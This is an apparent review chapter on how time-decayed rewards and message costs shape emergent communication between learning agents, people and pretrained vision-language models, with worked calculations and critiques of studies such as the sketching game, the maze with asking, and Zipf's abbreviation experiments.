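The best time to answer moves from step 0 to step 1 with the shrinking penalty and to step 2 with the constant one, so accuracy rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. The reward for right answers decays at the same rate in all three columns. A constant penalty makes the listener wait longer than a shrinking one because the second symbol prevents errors that would incur the full penalty. With a decay of 0.85, the best time is step 2 in all three cases, so the choice of penalty makes no difference.

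Shrinking the reward and the penalty together over time makes a large difference to a listener that has no information about the target. Suppose there are three equally likely candidates and the messages are still random, so reading them doesn't help. If a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, the expected value of guessing at step 0 is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If both scores are multiplied by 0.85 at each step, the same guess is worth −0.28 at step 1 and −0.11 at step 7, so the listener should wait as long as it can. The same holds for any listener whose confidence is below one half and isn't going to improve.

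If the penalty stays at 1 while the reward decays, waiting lowers the value of a guess, to −0.38 after one step. A listener that must eventually answer should therefore guess at once. With no penalty, the value of a guess falls from 0.33 now to 0.28 one step later, so the listener should again guess at once.

Frazier and Yu's condition on missed deadlines leads to the same result. If we treat the decay as a random deadline, being cut off gives a reward of 0, halfway between the 1 for a right answer and the −1 for a wrong one. On their scale, this makes the deadline penalty $d$ equal to 0.5. A blind guess between two candidates also has an expected loss of 0.5, so the listener has no preference between guessing and being cut off. With three candidates, the expected loss from guessing is 0.67, so the listener would rather be cut off.

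### The immediate-guess trap

A reward that decays as the listener takes longer to answer, with no penalty for errors, can stop a language from forming. At the start of training, the listener gets more reward by guessing before it reads anything, so it learns to do that. The message then affects neither the guess nor the reward.

The speaker learns nothing from such a reward. If the average reward for target $x$ is $\bar{R}$ whatever message $m$ the speaker sends, the average REINFORCE update, with baseline $B$, is

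$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-B)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\big] = (\bar{R}-B)\sum_m \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(m \mid x) = 0.$$

The sum is zero because the message probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. Individual lucky guesses still reinforce whatever message the speaker sent. The speaker's habits may drift as a result, but nothing connects them to the target in a way the listener could use.

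The listener will stop guessing immediately only if it expects a higher reward from reading the first symbol. With three candidates and a decay of 0.85, reading that symbol must raise its accuracy above 39%, since 0.85 × 0.39 is about one third, the expected reward for guessing. With a decay of 0.6, accuracy must exceed 56%. In Cope and McBurney's analysis, agents that could gain by not communicating had to pass the same kind of threshold. Under the milder decay, a perfect one-symbol code would yield a reward of 0.85, compared with 0.33 for guessing, so communicating is a much better policy, even though the agents may never find it.

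The threshold is higher if the useful information arrives late. A code that takes $k$ symbols to identify the target beats a blind guess among $n$ candidates only if $\gamma^k > 1/n$. With three candidates and a decay of 0.6, a perfect code that takes three symbols earns 0.22, less than the 0.33 from guessing, and more exploration can't make that code worth using.

Even when the listener waits and wins, the agents learn less from the win because the decay shrinks the reward. With a decay factor of 0.6 per step and no baseline, a win at step 3 changes the speaker's policy about a fifth as much as a win at step 0.

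One safeguard is to make the listener receive part of the message before it can answer. Qiu and colleagues' listener can't choose an image until the speaker has drawn five strokes, so even its earliest answer can depend on the drawing. Encouraging exploration also helps. Lazaridou and colleagues added an entropy term for both the speaker's and the listener's choices, and in a game where the listener can wait before answering, such a term would make it sometimes keep reading.

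A designer might also begin without any decay and introduce it once the agents communicate well. *LazImpa* does this with its length penalty, and *Over-communicate no more* (2022) tried it with a penalty per message. In the latter, starting the penalty at zero kept it from stifling early exploration, but once the agents had a working protocol, they hardly changed it as the penalty rose.

Shrinking the penalty for errors over time also removes the reason to guess immediately, so a listener that can't yet interpret the message stays in the round long enough to read all of it. But if running out of time carries no penalty, the listener's best policy is never to answer, and the speaker gets no feedback. Forcing the listener to answer at the last step avoids this. With a decay of 0.85 and a limit of seven steps, a blind guess at that step loses only 0.11 on average. Once the listener starts to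 use what it has read, its answer depends on the message and gives the speaker feedback.

### What the speaker should send first

Once the listener uses the message, a time-decayed reward gives the speaker a reason to put its most discriminating information first. If confidence after $t$ symbols is $p_t$ and only correct answers are rewarded, the pair can earn the largest value of $\gamma^t p_t$. Moving a more discriminating symbol forward raises $p_t$ at the steps between its new and old positions and leaves confidence after the complete message unchanged, so the largest value can rise but can't fall. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues expected their speaker to draw informative strokes as early as possible.

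In the worked example, the three symbols raised confidence by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.04. Suppose the speaker sent them in the opposite order and each still added the same amount, so that confidence went from 0.50 to 0.54, 0.69 and 0.99. With a decay of 0.85, the listener would have to read all three symbols, and the pair would earn 0.61 instead of the 0.69 they earn with the original order. REINFORCE strengthens the original order more because its correct answers come earlier and earn more reward.

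With a decay of 0.6 and no penalty for errors, the listener should guess immediately whichever order the speaker uses, so the speaker has no reason to improve the order. If a wrong answer loses the same decayed amount that a correct one earns, the better order earns 0.36 and the reverse order 0.21. A harsher decay therefore doesn't always put more pressure on the speaker to be clear early, since the pressure disappears once the listener stops reading.

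Which attribute best distinguishes the target depends on the candidates. In a game with one target and one random distractor, objects might have ten equally common colours and two equally common sizes. The speaker can't see the distractor and has one symbol for each attribute. Naming the colour identifies the target 90% of the time, and naming the size does so half the time. The listener sees both candidates, so it can tell whether both still match the message. With a decay of 0.85 per symbol, it should answer after the first symbol if that identifies the target and otherwise wait for the second. The two agents then earn an average reward of 0.82 if the colour comes first and 0.77 if the size comes first.

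With a decay of 0.6, a listener that hears the colour and is still tied between two candidates should guess. Waiting for the second symbol would raise its chance of being right to only 0.75, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, compared with 0.50 for guessing immediately. The listener would never wait to hear the size, so the speaker would get no useful feedback about that symbol, and the language might well lose its words for size. This can happen without a penalty on message length because the listener shortens the conversation by answering early.

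A time-decayed reward puts narrower pressure on word order than the incremental reward that Zhang and colleagues used, where every position counted. Here, only the listener's confidence when it answers counts, so if it needs two symbols either way, their order doesn't affect the reward.

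## What agents did under time pressure

Agents can learn to keep some conversations short even when the reward ignores time. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017), Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues trained a speaker that saw a photograph of a mammal and a listener that had written descriptions of all the mammals in the game. On each turn, the speaker sent a string of bits, and the listener either chose a description or sent a string of bits back. A round could last up to ten turns, and a correct answer earned the same reward on any turn.

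### Longer conversations about harder animals

The agents trained on 60 mammals. On new photographs of those animals, the listener's first choice was right 86.0% of the time, and its top six choices included the right description 96.6% of the time. To measure how hard each animal was to recognise, the researchers trained a separate image classifier and scored it animal by animal. The agents' conversations tended to be shorter for animals on which the classifier scored higher (correlation −0.81).

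Shorter conversations also ended in more accurate answers. The listener spent its extra turns on animals it was likely to get wrong anyway, so this doesn't contradict the speed-accuracy trade-off. Measuring the trade-off would require making the listener answer about the same photographs after different numbers of turns. The listener's uncertainty fell almost steadily during a conversation, and the listener tended to stop once its uncertainty levelled off. For example, when the target was a wolf, the probabilities it assigned to similar animals fell as the conversation went on.

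A reward for the final answer alone gives the listener no reason to stop before turn ten, so something else must have kept the easy conversations short, possibly the entropy term that the researchers applied to the listener's choice between stopping and continuing. This term pushes the probability of stopping towards one half, and a listener that stops with that probability on every turn takes about two turns on average. With an easy animal, an early answer is usually right, so nothing counteracts the push. With a hard one, early answers are often wrong, so REINFORCE makes stopping less likely. These effects would make conversations longer for harder animals even without a time penalty. This is an inference from the loss function, and training without the entropy term would test it.

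The pattern was weaker for ten mammals that the agents had not trained on. With 32-bit messages, the right description was among the listener's top seven choices up to 45% of the time, against 10% by chance. The listener's uncertainty no longer fell steadily, so it had a poorer basis for deciding when to stop. Using fewer bits per message also reduced accuracy on these animals, though it made little difference for familiar ones.

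### Sketching against a decaying reward

Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a direct reason to be quick. The speaker saw a photograph, for example, of a rabbit, and drew five strokes per step on a shared canvas. The listener saw three photographs, including one of a different rabbit, and could choose one or wait for more strokes. A round lasted up to seven steps. The reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one both started at 1 and were multiplied by 0.85 with each step.

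The speaker had learned to sketch the outlines of objects in photographs before the game began, and the listener used an image-recognition network already trained on other data. The agents played with ten photographs from each of 30 categories. The researchers then tested them on new photographs from those categories and on photographs from ten new categories.

In the main comparisons, the researchers varied whether the listener could answer early and whether the speaker's way of drawing could change during training. The table gives accuracy and the average number of steps, over five runs per condition.

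| Early answers | Speaker learns | Training photographs | New photographs, same categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98.07% in 1.03 | 70.37% in 2.36 | 39.40% in 3.76 |
| Yes | No | 99.60% in 2.41 | 71.80% in 3.83 | 45.40% in 4.75 |
| No | Yes | 86.27% in 7 | 67.93% in 7 | 38.40% in 7 |
| No | No | 99.47% in 7 | 76.80% in 7 | 48.00% in 7 |

When both agents could learn and the listener could answer early, nearly every round on the training photographs ended after the first five strokes. The pair was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than with a fixed speaker, but finished 1.38 steps sooner on average. If we treat every round as having the average length, this raised the reward per round from about 0.67 to 0.81. The agents could hardly have been faster, since the listener had to see at least one step of drawing.

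The drawings became simpler and more uniform. The speaker reduced rabbits to long ears, giraffes to a long neck and deer to antlers. It drew pigs as a single line on the right of the canvas, which looks more like an arbitrary symbol than a picture. A new classifier categorized the drawings from this condition more accurately than it did the original photographs or the drawings from any other condition.

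When the listener had to wait for all seven steps, letting the speaker learn lowered accuracy on the training photographs to 86.27%, compared with 99.47% for a speaker whose drawings never changed. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a speaker can't learn which strokes are informative when the listener never responds to a partial drawing. The listener also makes only one decision per round instead of up to seven, so the agents get less feedback to learn from.

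The gap between 98.07% and 86.27% is evidence for the combined effect of letting the listener answer early and rewarding speed. It doesn't show what the decay contributed on its own, because no condition let the listener answer early without a penalty for waiting.

Agents in a fifth condition had only one step. Their accuracy was 22.87% on the training photographs, with large differences between runs, and 9.60% on new categories. Random guessing among three candidates would be right a third of the time, so the listener probably chose to wait in many rounds, which ended the round without an answer. Under this reward, a listener that can't yet read the drawings does best not to answer, which leaves the speaker without feedback. Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of sequential decisions and of more complex drawings, but the incentive to wait may also have contributed.

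### Why the rounds grew before they shrank

In both conditions with early answers, the average number of steps rose early in training and then gradually fell. Qiu and colleagues liken this to the way people simplify their drawings over repeated games.

The decaying penalty may explain the early rise, because it gives the listener a reason to delay as long as its answers are wrong more than half the time. However, the researchers did not test the penalty separately. The listener may also have needed more strokes at first because it had not yet learned to recognise unfinished drawings. The rise also occurred with a fixed speaker, so it does not depend on changes in how the speaker draws, but this result fits both explanations. Keeping the penalty constant and making the listener answer at the last step could separate them. This would remove the incentive to delay a blind guess, so any remaining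 rise would suggest that the listener needed more strokes.

Rounds also took longer for new categories, at 3.76 steps compared with 1.03 for the training photographs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents, like people, return to more lifelike drawing when they have no convention for a target. The listener's decision rule could be a simpler explanation. The listener compares the canvas with each candidate and with the previous canvas, and it waits if the previous canvas is the closest match. Candidates from unfamiliar categories probably match the drawing poorly, so the listener would wait more often even if the speaker drew the same way.

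Even with the extra steps, the agents' accuracy was low, at 39.40%. Qiu and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, which counts waiting as a fourth possible answer. The agents did only about six points better than the 33% expected from guessing blindly among three photographs.

### Short rounds that come from poor learning

Qiu and colleagues also trained agents with a milder decay of 0.95 per step and compared their training method with REINFORCE. Their method uses learned estimates of future reward and passes the training signal back through the drawing program to the speaker's strokes. With it, the number of steps settled reliably under both decays. Agents trained with REINFORCE learned much more slowly, and their number of steps varied widely under the 0.95 decay.

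Agents trained with REINFORCE also ended up with short rounds, so the researchers checked whether the rounds had shortened because additional strokes had stopped helping. At intervals during training, they disabled early answers and measured accuracy after one, three, five and seven steps. If that was the reason, a pair's accuracy after three steps should rise first, and its accuracy after one step should then catch up without overtaking it.

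That is what happened with Qiu and colleagues' own method. With REINFORCE and the same decay, accuracy after one step overtook accuracy after three, even though the listener saw more of the drawing after three. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents avoided long rounds because they had never learned to play them. The agents may also have failed to learn long rounds because the listener already answered after one step and so got little practice with longer drawings. In either case, the average number of steps alone would not reveal the problem.

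### A maze where asking takes a move

*Over-communicate no more* used a maze instead of a referential game. The listener had to walk to a goal that only the speaker could see. In the main maze, the goal was in one of four corners, nine moves from the start and past two junctions. Both agents earned a reward of 1 if the listener arrived within 100 steps, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The speaker had five symbols, including a null symbol that counted as silence.

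The researchers compared four ways of handling messages:

- **Free messages.** The speaker sent a symbol at every step at no charge.
- **A fixed penalty.** The speaker lost 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for every symbol other than the null.
- **A rising penalty.** The penalty started at zero and increased in stages, usually after the pair had reached a set success rate between 92% and 97%.
- **Asking.** The listener received a symbol only if it had stayed in place on the previous step. It therefore paid an opportunity cost of communication, meaning that it gave up a useful action (a move) to get a message.

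Without a penalty for messages, the agents learned to reach the goal but sent a message at every step. With fixed penalties, the successful pairs sent somewhat fewer messages, but very few pairs learned to reach the goal reliably. The size of the penalties helps to explain why. A speaker that chose evenly among its five symbols would send about 80 penalized messages in a failed round of 100 steps. Its total penalty before discounting would be 0.8, 4 or 8, depending on the penalty per message, while the maximum reward for a round is 1. Speakers therefore learned early in training to stay silent, before the listener could learn what any symbol meant.

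The rising penalty avoided this problem, and success rates were similar to those without a penalty. But the pairs sent only slightly fewer messages, and the number stayed almost constant as the penalty rose. A likely reason is that one agent can't shorten an established code alone. Skipping a message helps the speaker only if the listener makes the right move anyway. A listener used to a symbol at every step may have no useful response to the null symbol, or may already take it to mean some other move. If the listener stands still, the speaker has to send the skipped message one step later and incurs the penalty anyway. The agents also took random actions only 1% of the time, so they had few chances to discover a shorter code together.

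Asking worked much better. A listener that could see the three squares ahead asked about 2.06 times per round, compared with an optimum of 2 without memory, one request at each junction. A listener that could see nothing asked 9.76 times, compared with an optimum of 9, one request for every move. Success rates stayed close to those with free messages, although the listener took slightly longer routes in some mazes.

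Each request delayed arrival by one step, which reduced the reward by only 1%, about the same as the smallest fixed penalty. But a fixed penalty also applies in failed rounds, while a delay only reduces the reward for reaching the goal. A pair that never reaches the goal therefore loses almost nothing by asking. The loss grows automatically as the agents succeed more often, whereas the length penalty in *LazImpa* was designed to grow with success.

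Asking also let the listener decide when the speaker sent a message. The listener can detect when it is in a corridor and needs no help, while in the other conditions the speaker had to decide when to stay silent. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this control from the effect of losing a move. That would require a condition in which asking brought a penalty instead of using up a move.

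Listeners with memory needed only one message naming the goal, but they still asked at both junctions. The researchers suggest that listeners learn to use information more easily when they can act on it immediately. In another test, the speaker had to choose its whole message at the start of the round. With a one-symbol message, even the best pairs needed 12 steps instead of 9, and pairs failed when the listener couldn't see the maze.

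### Whether speed counts after a wrong answer

In Sadler and colleagues' game, a speaker guides a listener to one puzzle piece among several. The reward combines time, the speaker's effort and the outcome. The time term, $1 - 0.9\,T/T_{\max}$, follows *BabyAI* (2018), a platform for training agents to carry out written instructions. In BabyAI, an agent earns this term only if it completes its task, so any failure earns zero, regardless of speed. Sadler and colleagues add the term whatever the outcome.

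This gives a pair a reason to fail quickly. Taking a wrong piece and taking no piece both carry a penalty of 1, but with equal effort, a wrong piece at step 5 scores 0.375 more than running out of time at step 30. A listener with no idea of the target should therefore take any piece at once, which might also be right. This incentive is much weaker for a listener that is still learning from the messages. Each step lowers the score by 0.015, so waiting is worthwhile if another step raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.75 percentage points.

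The reward in these experiments may not have included the time term. The published average rewards closely match the sum of the outcome and effort terms, but they don't match the full formula.

| Speaker and listener | Published reward | Full formula | Outcome and effort only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent, cautious listener | 0.00 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Always describes the target, cautious listener | −1.04 | −0.97 | −1.04 |
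| Always silent, eager listener | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Trained speakers, all listeners | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The paper's stated maximum reward, 1.83, does match the full formula. The mismatch may come only from how the researchers calculated the table, but until that is settled, the study is better evidence about effort than about speed.

Only the speaker learned. The listener was a hand-written program, so it couldn't have learned to guess quickly. A cautious listener took a piece only when told to, while an eager one took a likely piece on its own. The trained speakers succeeded in 92% of test rounds, in 13.58 steps on average, about two more than the shortest route. They stayed silent in 31% of steps. With eager listeners they used less effort than with cautious ones (8.72 against 10.72) but succeeded slightly less often (91% against 94%).

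The companion study *Sharing the Cost of Success* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2024) trained listeners as well as speakers and counted both agents' effort. Time counts here too, even when a pair fails, and the published scores of the most successful pairs do fit the full formula. On the smallest boards, a trained speaker with a hand-written listener succeeded every time, taking 5.19 steps on average, compared with 7.16 for two hand-written agents. The speaker did this by telling the listener where to move at almost every step.

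The researchers had hoped for a speaker that describes the piece once and then speaks only when needed. They point out that remote control takes more effort per step than the hand-written pair (1.51 against 1.36). But the score depends on total effort, and remote control took fewer steps. Multiplying effort per step by the number of steps gives about 7.8 for remote control and 9.7 for the hand-written pair.

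Effort per step also makes a later result look better than it was. After a listener had learned to follow a fixed, already trained speaker, the researchers let both agents continue learning together. Effort per step fell from 1.77 to 1.71, which the researchers present as progress towards sharing the work. But rounds grew from 6.15 to 7.20 steps, so total effort rose by about 13%, and the average score fell from 1.73 to 1.63. Part of the decline may have occurred because the researchers tested the final version of this pair instead of its best one.

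### Speed, accuracy and unfamiliar targets

In the sketching game and the maze, agents became faster or communicated less with little loss of success on the tasks they had trained on. Both studies also found benefits from giving the listener some control. Letting it end the round in the sketching game worked better than making it wait, and letting it request messages in the maze worked better than sending it one at every step. Evtimova and colleagues found that a listener that can decide when to stop adjusts the conversation's length to its difficulty even when the reward doesn't count time. A designer therefore can't conclude that a time penalty is what made rounds shorter for easy targets than for hard ones.

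Performance on unfamiliar targets was much worse, but early answers don't seem to be the main reason. On new categories in the sketching game, the fastest pair reached 39.40%, compared with 48.00% for a fixed speaker and a listener that waited seven steps. Most of that loss came from letting the speaker learn, which lowered accuracy by 6.0 points when early answers were allowed and by 9.6 when they weren't. Allowing early answers lowered accuracy by 2.6 points with a fixed speaker, slightly more than the standard deviation of about 2 points between runs. With a learning speaker, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, well within the standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

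The speaker's new conventions suited the categories it had practised on but preserved less of the similarity between categories than the unchanged drawings did. The similarity in meaning between two categories' names correlated with the similarity between their drawings at 0.43 for the fastest pair and 0.55 for the unchanged drawings. Qiu and colleagues write that the evolved drawings preserve meaning better, but these figures show the opposite.

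*Sharing the Cost of Success* reports a similar result on larger boards. The listener that had learned to follow a fixed speaker succeeded on 99% of the smallest boards, the size it had trained on, and 93% of the largest. After both agents had continued learning together, the success rates were 96% and 69%. For two agents that learned together from the start, they were 95% and 55%. In both studies, agents that could adapt to each other depended more on the conditions they had trained in. The maze experiments don't test this, because the agents met every possible goal during training.

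## People and pretrained models under the same pressures

Most of the agents discussed so far began with no words and had to invent a code. People and pretrained language models already have a language, so when a reward favours short messages, they can shorten expressions that the listener already understands. A designer can also instruct a model to be brief instead of rewarding it for brevity. Galke and Raviv caution that most similarities between large language models and people can be explained by training on human text. A model that communicates as efficiently as a person may only have copied the habit, so the most useful experiments change the incentive and keep the rest of the game the same.

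### Two plants and three names

Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, tested Zipf's explanation on people. They taught 124 participants, recruited online, the names of two plant-like alien objects. One object appeared 24 times in training and the other 8 times. Each had its own long name, *zopekil* or *zopudon*, and both shared the short name *zop*. Participants saw each object with its long name half the time and with *zop* the other half.

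In the test, participants saw one object at a time and chose which of its two names to use. The frequent object still came up three times as often. There were four conditions:

- **Accuracy and speed.** Participants played in pairs. To send a name, the speaker held down the mouse while the letters appeared 1.2 seconds apart, so *zop* took about 3.6 seconds and a long name about 8.4. The researchers promised a bonus to the pair with the fastest time and the most correct answers.
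- **Accuracy only.** Pairs could send either name instantly. The researchers asked them to get as many answers right as possible, but offered no bonus because the game was so easy.
- **Speed only.** Participants played alone and had to enter names the slow way. The fastest player earned a bonus.
- **Neither.** Participants played alone, and the program recorded either name instantly.

The table shows how often a typical participant used *zop* in the second half of the test, calculated from Kanwal and colleagues' published regression.

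| Condition | *Zop* for the frequent object | *Zop* for the rare object |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and speed | 89% | 13% |
| Accuracy only | under 1% | under 1% |
| Speed only | 98% | 98% |
| Neither | 30% | 10% |

Only the pairs under both pressures reliably gave the short name to the frequent object and kept the long name for the rare one. That code takes 4.8 seconds per message on average and is never ambiguous. The reverse assignment is also unambiguous but takes 7.2 seconds. Sending *zop* for everything takes 3.6 seconds, but the listener's best strategy is then to always guess the frequent object, which is right 75% of the time. The bonus rules didn't specify how many seconds an error was worth, so we can't tell from the experiment when people would stop naming the rare object. The agents in the seven-input example should stop naming rare objects when the penalty per symbol is too high.

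In the condition with both pressures, the average name for the frequent object became shorter over the rounds, while the name for the rare object stayed long throughout. Repetition alone doesn't explain this result. In earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer and by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, people shortened their descriptions of an object as they referred to it repeatedly, until a long phrase about an upside-down martini glass became just "martini". Those speakers could use all of English, so they could shorten every description without confusing anyone.

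About 14 of 40 participants ended up with the reverse of the best code or another inferior one. Which object they had seen first made no difference. Kanwal and colleagues suspect that a player sometimes sent *zop* for the rare object early on, the partner understood, and switching later would have caused errors. Pairs in the maze experiment similarly kept sending nearly as many messages after the penalty for them rose.

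When only accuracy counted, people used long names for everything, which resembles the neural agents' tendency to send messages of nearly the maximum length. But people needed the long names to be understood, while the agents had more than enough short messages available. With neither pressure, people still used the short name more often for the frequent object, the opposite of the agents' anti-efficient codes. They may have brought that habit from their own languages.

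Participants picked names from a menu rather than inventing them. Their comments afterwards suggest that some came to think of *zop* as the frequent object's name, while others still thought of it as short for *zopekil*. The experiment therefore shows a change in which words people used, but leaves open whether their mental vocabulary changed too. A predictive context, like frequency, can also make a short word safe to use. In *Language-users choose short words in predictive contexts in an artificial language task*, Kanwal, Smith and colleagues report that people choose short words in such contexts.

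### Training a model to shorten its descriptions

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model that could already produce English. Their speaker, based on Google's Gemma-3-12B, described one of four images in each of 20 rounds, and each image came up five times. Both players could look back at the earlier rounds. Many people use fewer words as such a game goes on, but multimodal models without special training tend to keep giving full descriptions.

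At each round of a simulated game, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target and a listener model guessed from each one. A program then paired better descriptions with worse ones, and training made the better one in each pair more likely relative to the other. The researchers compared three definitions of "better". Suppose the four descriptions are these:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
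|---|---|---|
| a brown dog catching a frisbee | 6 | right |
| dog catching frisbee | 3 | right |
| brown dog | 2 | wrong |
| dog | 1 | wrong |

If only success counts, the two longer descriptions beat the two shorter ones, and the three-word description has no advantage over the six-word one. If only brevity counts, "dog" beats the other three. If both count, "dog catching frisbee" wins because it is the shortest description that worked.

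The combined rule has no per-word penalty. It ranks any description that leads to a right answer above any that leads to a wrong one, and uses length only to choose between descriptions that worked. The speaker therefore has no incentive to give up on a target that needs a long description, as it might under a high length penalty. The rule's weakness is that it relies on a single guess per description. With four images, a vague description will sometimes succeed by luck, and if it is also the shortest, training will favour it.

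The program compared only descriptions from the same round, so the speaker earned nothing directly for using a shorter message than in the previous round. Messages can still shrink over a game because the listener learns from earlier rounds, so "frisbee" may be enough once "dog catching frisbee" has worked.

With human listeners, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over the game while success rose by 15% (the paper's introduction gives 16%). For tangrams, abstract shapes with no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people responded faster to this speaker than to one trained on success alone.

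The speaker trained on success alone was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% over the game. It learned to reuse wording that had worked, but not to shorten it. Brevity therefore came with some loss of accuracy, even under a rule that put success first. The speaker trained on cost alone sent short messages, and its accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance. The researchers tested it only with model listeners, so the evidence that training needs both terms is partly simulated, though it would be surprising if people could understand messages that a capable model couldn't.

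How much the messages shorten also depends on the model. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker based on another model, Pixtral, in the same way, its messages to a model listener shrank by only 13%, from 8.95 words to 7.74.

People also took the speaker's role, earning four cents for each correct answer and nothing for brevity. In the photograph games, 21 of 30 speakers settled on consistent and generally shorter wording, while the other nine kept writing long descriptions that changed from round to round. With tangrams, six speakers adapted and six did not. Vaduguru and colleagues don't know why some speakers failed to adapt. For those who did, the effort of typing may have been enough incentive. A model doesn't have that incentive, so the designer has to add a penalty for long messages to its training.

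Rewarding success alone can still change a known language in other ways. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) first taught agents one-word English colour names using data from games between people. They then trained the agents with REINFORCE, with a reward based on the probability the listener gave the right colour. People in the original games called a shade "green" next to grey and blue but "sage" next to other greens, and the agents' naming also changed with how fine a distinction they had to make. Every message was one word long, so more precise names did not make messages longer.

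### Asking for brevity in the prompt

A designer who can't retrain a model can still tell it to be brief. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tried this with four pretrained models in a discrimination game with ten candidate images, all visible to the speaker. In the first set of prompts, they asked for an ordinary description within a word limit. This table gives the accuracy of two of the models, each playing both roles.

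| Images | GPT-4o, 1 word | 5 words | 100 words | Qwen2-VL, 1 word | 5 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 78% | 94% | 97% | 70% | 73% | 72% |
| Photographs | 91% | 92% | 100% | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| Arrangements of simple solids | 50% | 88% | 95% | 51% | 62% | 63% |

Short messages reduce accuracy more for some images than for others. One word is often enough to pick out a photograph, but not an arrangement of several cubes and cylinders. Qwen2-VL was barely more accurate with 100 words than with five. Pixtral's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected by chance at every length, so short messages weren't its main problem.

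The models didn't always stay within the word limit either. In more detailed results for flags, Qwen2-VL averaged three words when the prompt allowed one. GPT-4o kept to one word, but sometimes by running several together, as in "redsunbluesky". Characters therefore measure length better than words here.

In a second set of prompts, Carmeli and colleagues asked the speaker to invent a concise vocabulary for the ten images and then use it to describe the target. The listener either received this vocabulary or made up its own from the same images. The prompt promised a reward for using as few words as possible, but there was no training, so the promise was only part of the instruction. The next table gives accuracy for flags when the prompt asked for one word, with the average number of characters in brackets.

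| Model | Ordinary language | Separate vocabularies | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% (8.5) | 74% (8.5) | 92% (8.6) |
| Qwen2-VL | 77% (16.7) | 46% (10.5) | 53% (10.7) |
| Pixtral | 10% (7.0) | 38% (9.3) | 39% (9.4) |

(GPT-4o's 64% here and 78% in the earlier table come from different runs, so the figures are best compared within each table.)

The same instruction affected the models quite differently. With separate vocabularies, GPT-4o gained ten points with messages of the same length. Qwen2-VL cut its messages by more than a third and lost 31 points. Training with a reward for correct answers would have discouraged such a loss, but a model that follows a prompt gets no correction when its short messages fail.

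Carmeli and colleagues conclude that models can develop protocols more efficient than natural language. GPT-4o's results on flags support this, but its results on photographs are less convincing. On photographs, its accuracy with separate vocabularies rose from 94% to 98%, but its messages also grew from 7.6 to 9.2 characters, so its accuracy per character fell.

The message lengths in the shared-vocabulary results also exclude the definitions of the invented words. The speaker sent the listener about ten words with their definitions, then used them to describe one target. If the definitions were counted, an ordinary description would have been far shorter. An invented vocabulary saves effort only if the pair uses it many times, and these games used a new set of images each round.

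Fifteen people also played listener to GPT-4o's descriptions of flags. They chose the right flag 85% of the time from ordinary descriptions of up to five words, and 43% of the time from single words in the invented vocabulary, which they hadn't seen before. The descriptions differed in length as well as language, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the unfamiliar words. The people who played with Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker had an easier task, since they saw the correct answer after every round and could learn what its short phrases meant.

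### When a long alert delays the next one

A long message can also delay the next one, because a speaker can't say two things at once. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, studied this with spoken alerts. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers for four delivery drones and had to click on any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A voice assistant could name a problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", or say only "battery low". Full alerts took 2.8 seconds on average and short ones 1.7, so five short alerts took about as long as three full ones.

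Before each scene, participants read a briefing that covered some of the coming problems. For one group, the assistant announced every problem in full, in order, until its speaking time ran out. For the other group, a planning program used the briefing to estimate what the listener already expected. It then chose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail, to make the listener's beliefs about the critical numbers as accurate as possible. A longer alert left less time for the next one, just as the listener in the maze gave up a move to receive a message.

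Participants with the planner caught 85.8% of problems, while those with an assistant that named everything in full caught 78.5%. The difference was largest for problems that arose late in a scene. By the fourth and fifth steps at which problems could appear, the second assistant had no speaking time left and announced none of the problems, and its participants caught 47.3% of them. The planner announced 83.2% of these late problems, and its participants caught 89.5%.

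People coped well with the short alerts, finding a problem that the alert referred to 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for full alerts. They took 620 milliseconds longer to click after a short alert ended, but because short alerts ended sooner, they still clicked about half a second earlier when timed from the start of the alert. The 95.3% is generous because one correct click was enough even if the alert fitted several problems. When an alert fitted two problems, people found both 70% of the time.

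Das and colleagues note that the planner differed from the other assistant in its choice of problems, timing and wording, so the study doesn't show that shorter wording caused the improvement. The choice of problems probably mattered a lot. The planner announced 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefings, while the other assistant announced 38.3%. The gain was also larger when the briefing had covered few problems (11.5 percentage points) than when it had covered most (3.3 points, not statistically significant). Earlier simulations had predicted the opposite, because a well-briefed listener can fill in more of what an alert omits. Testing a planner that could choose which problems to announce but had to name each one in full would help separate the effect of that choice from the effect of shorter wording.

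The planner also had exact information about what each participant had read, an advantage few real systems would have. If a planner overestimated the listener's knowledge, a short alert could leave the listener searching among several drones.

### What carries over from invented codes

Speakers need a reward for success as well as brevity, whether they are inventing a language or already know one. If long messages are penalized heavily, a speaker that starts without a language may send only the end symbol. People paid only for speed called both objects *zop*, and the speaker trained on the length penalty alone became nearly useless to its listener. Prompting for brevity has less predictable results, because telling a model to succeed may not make it any better at succeeding.

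The link between frequency and length has narrower support. Kanwal and colleagues showed that people give common things shorter names than rare ones. Vaduguru and colleagues presented every image equally often, so although their speaker shortened its descriptions as the game went on, this doesn't show the same effect.

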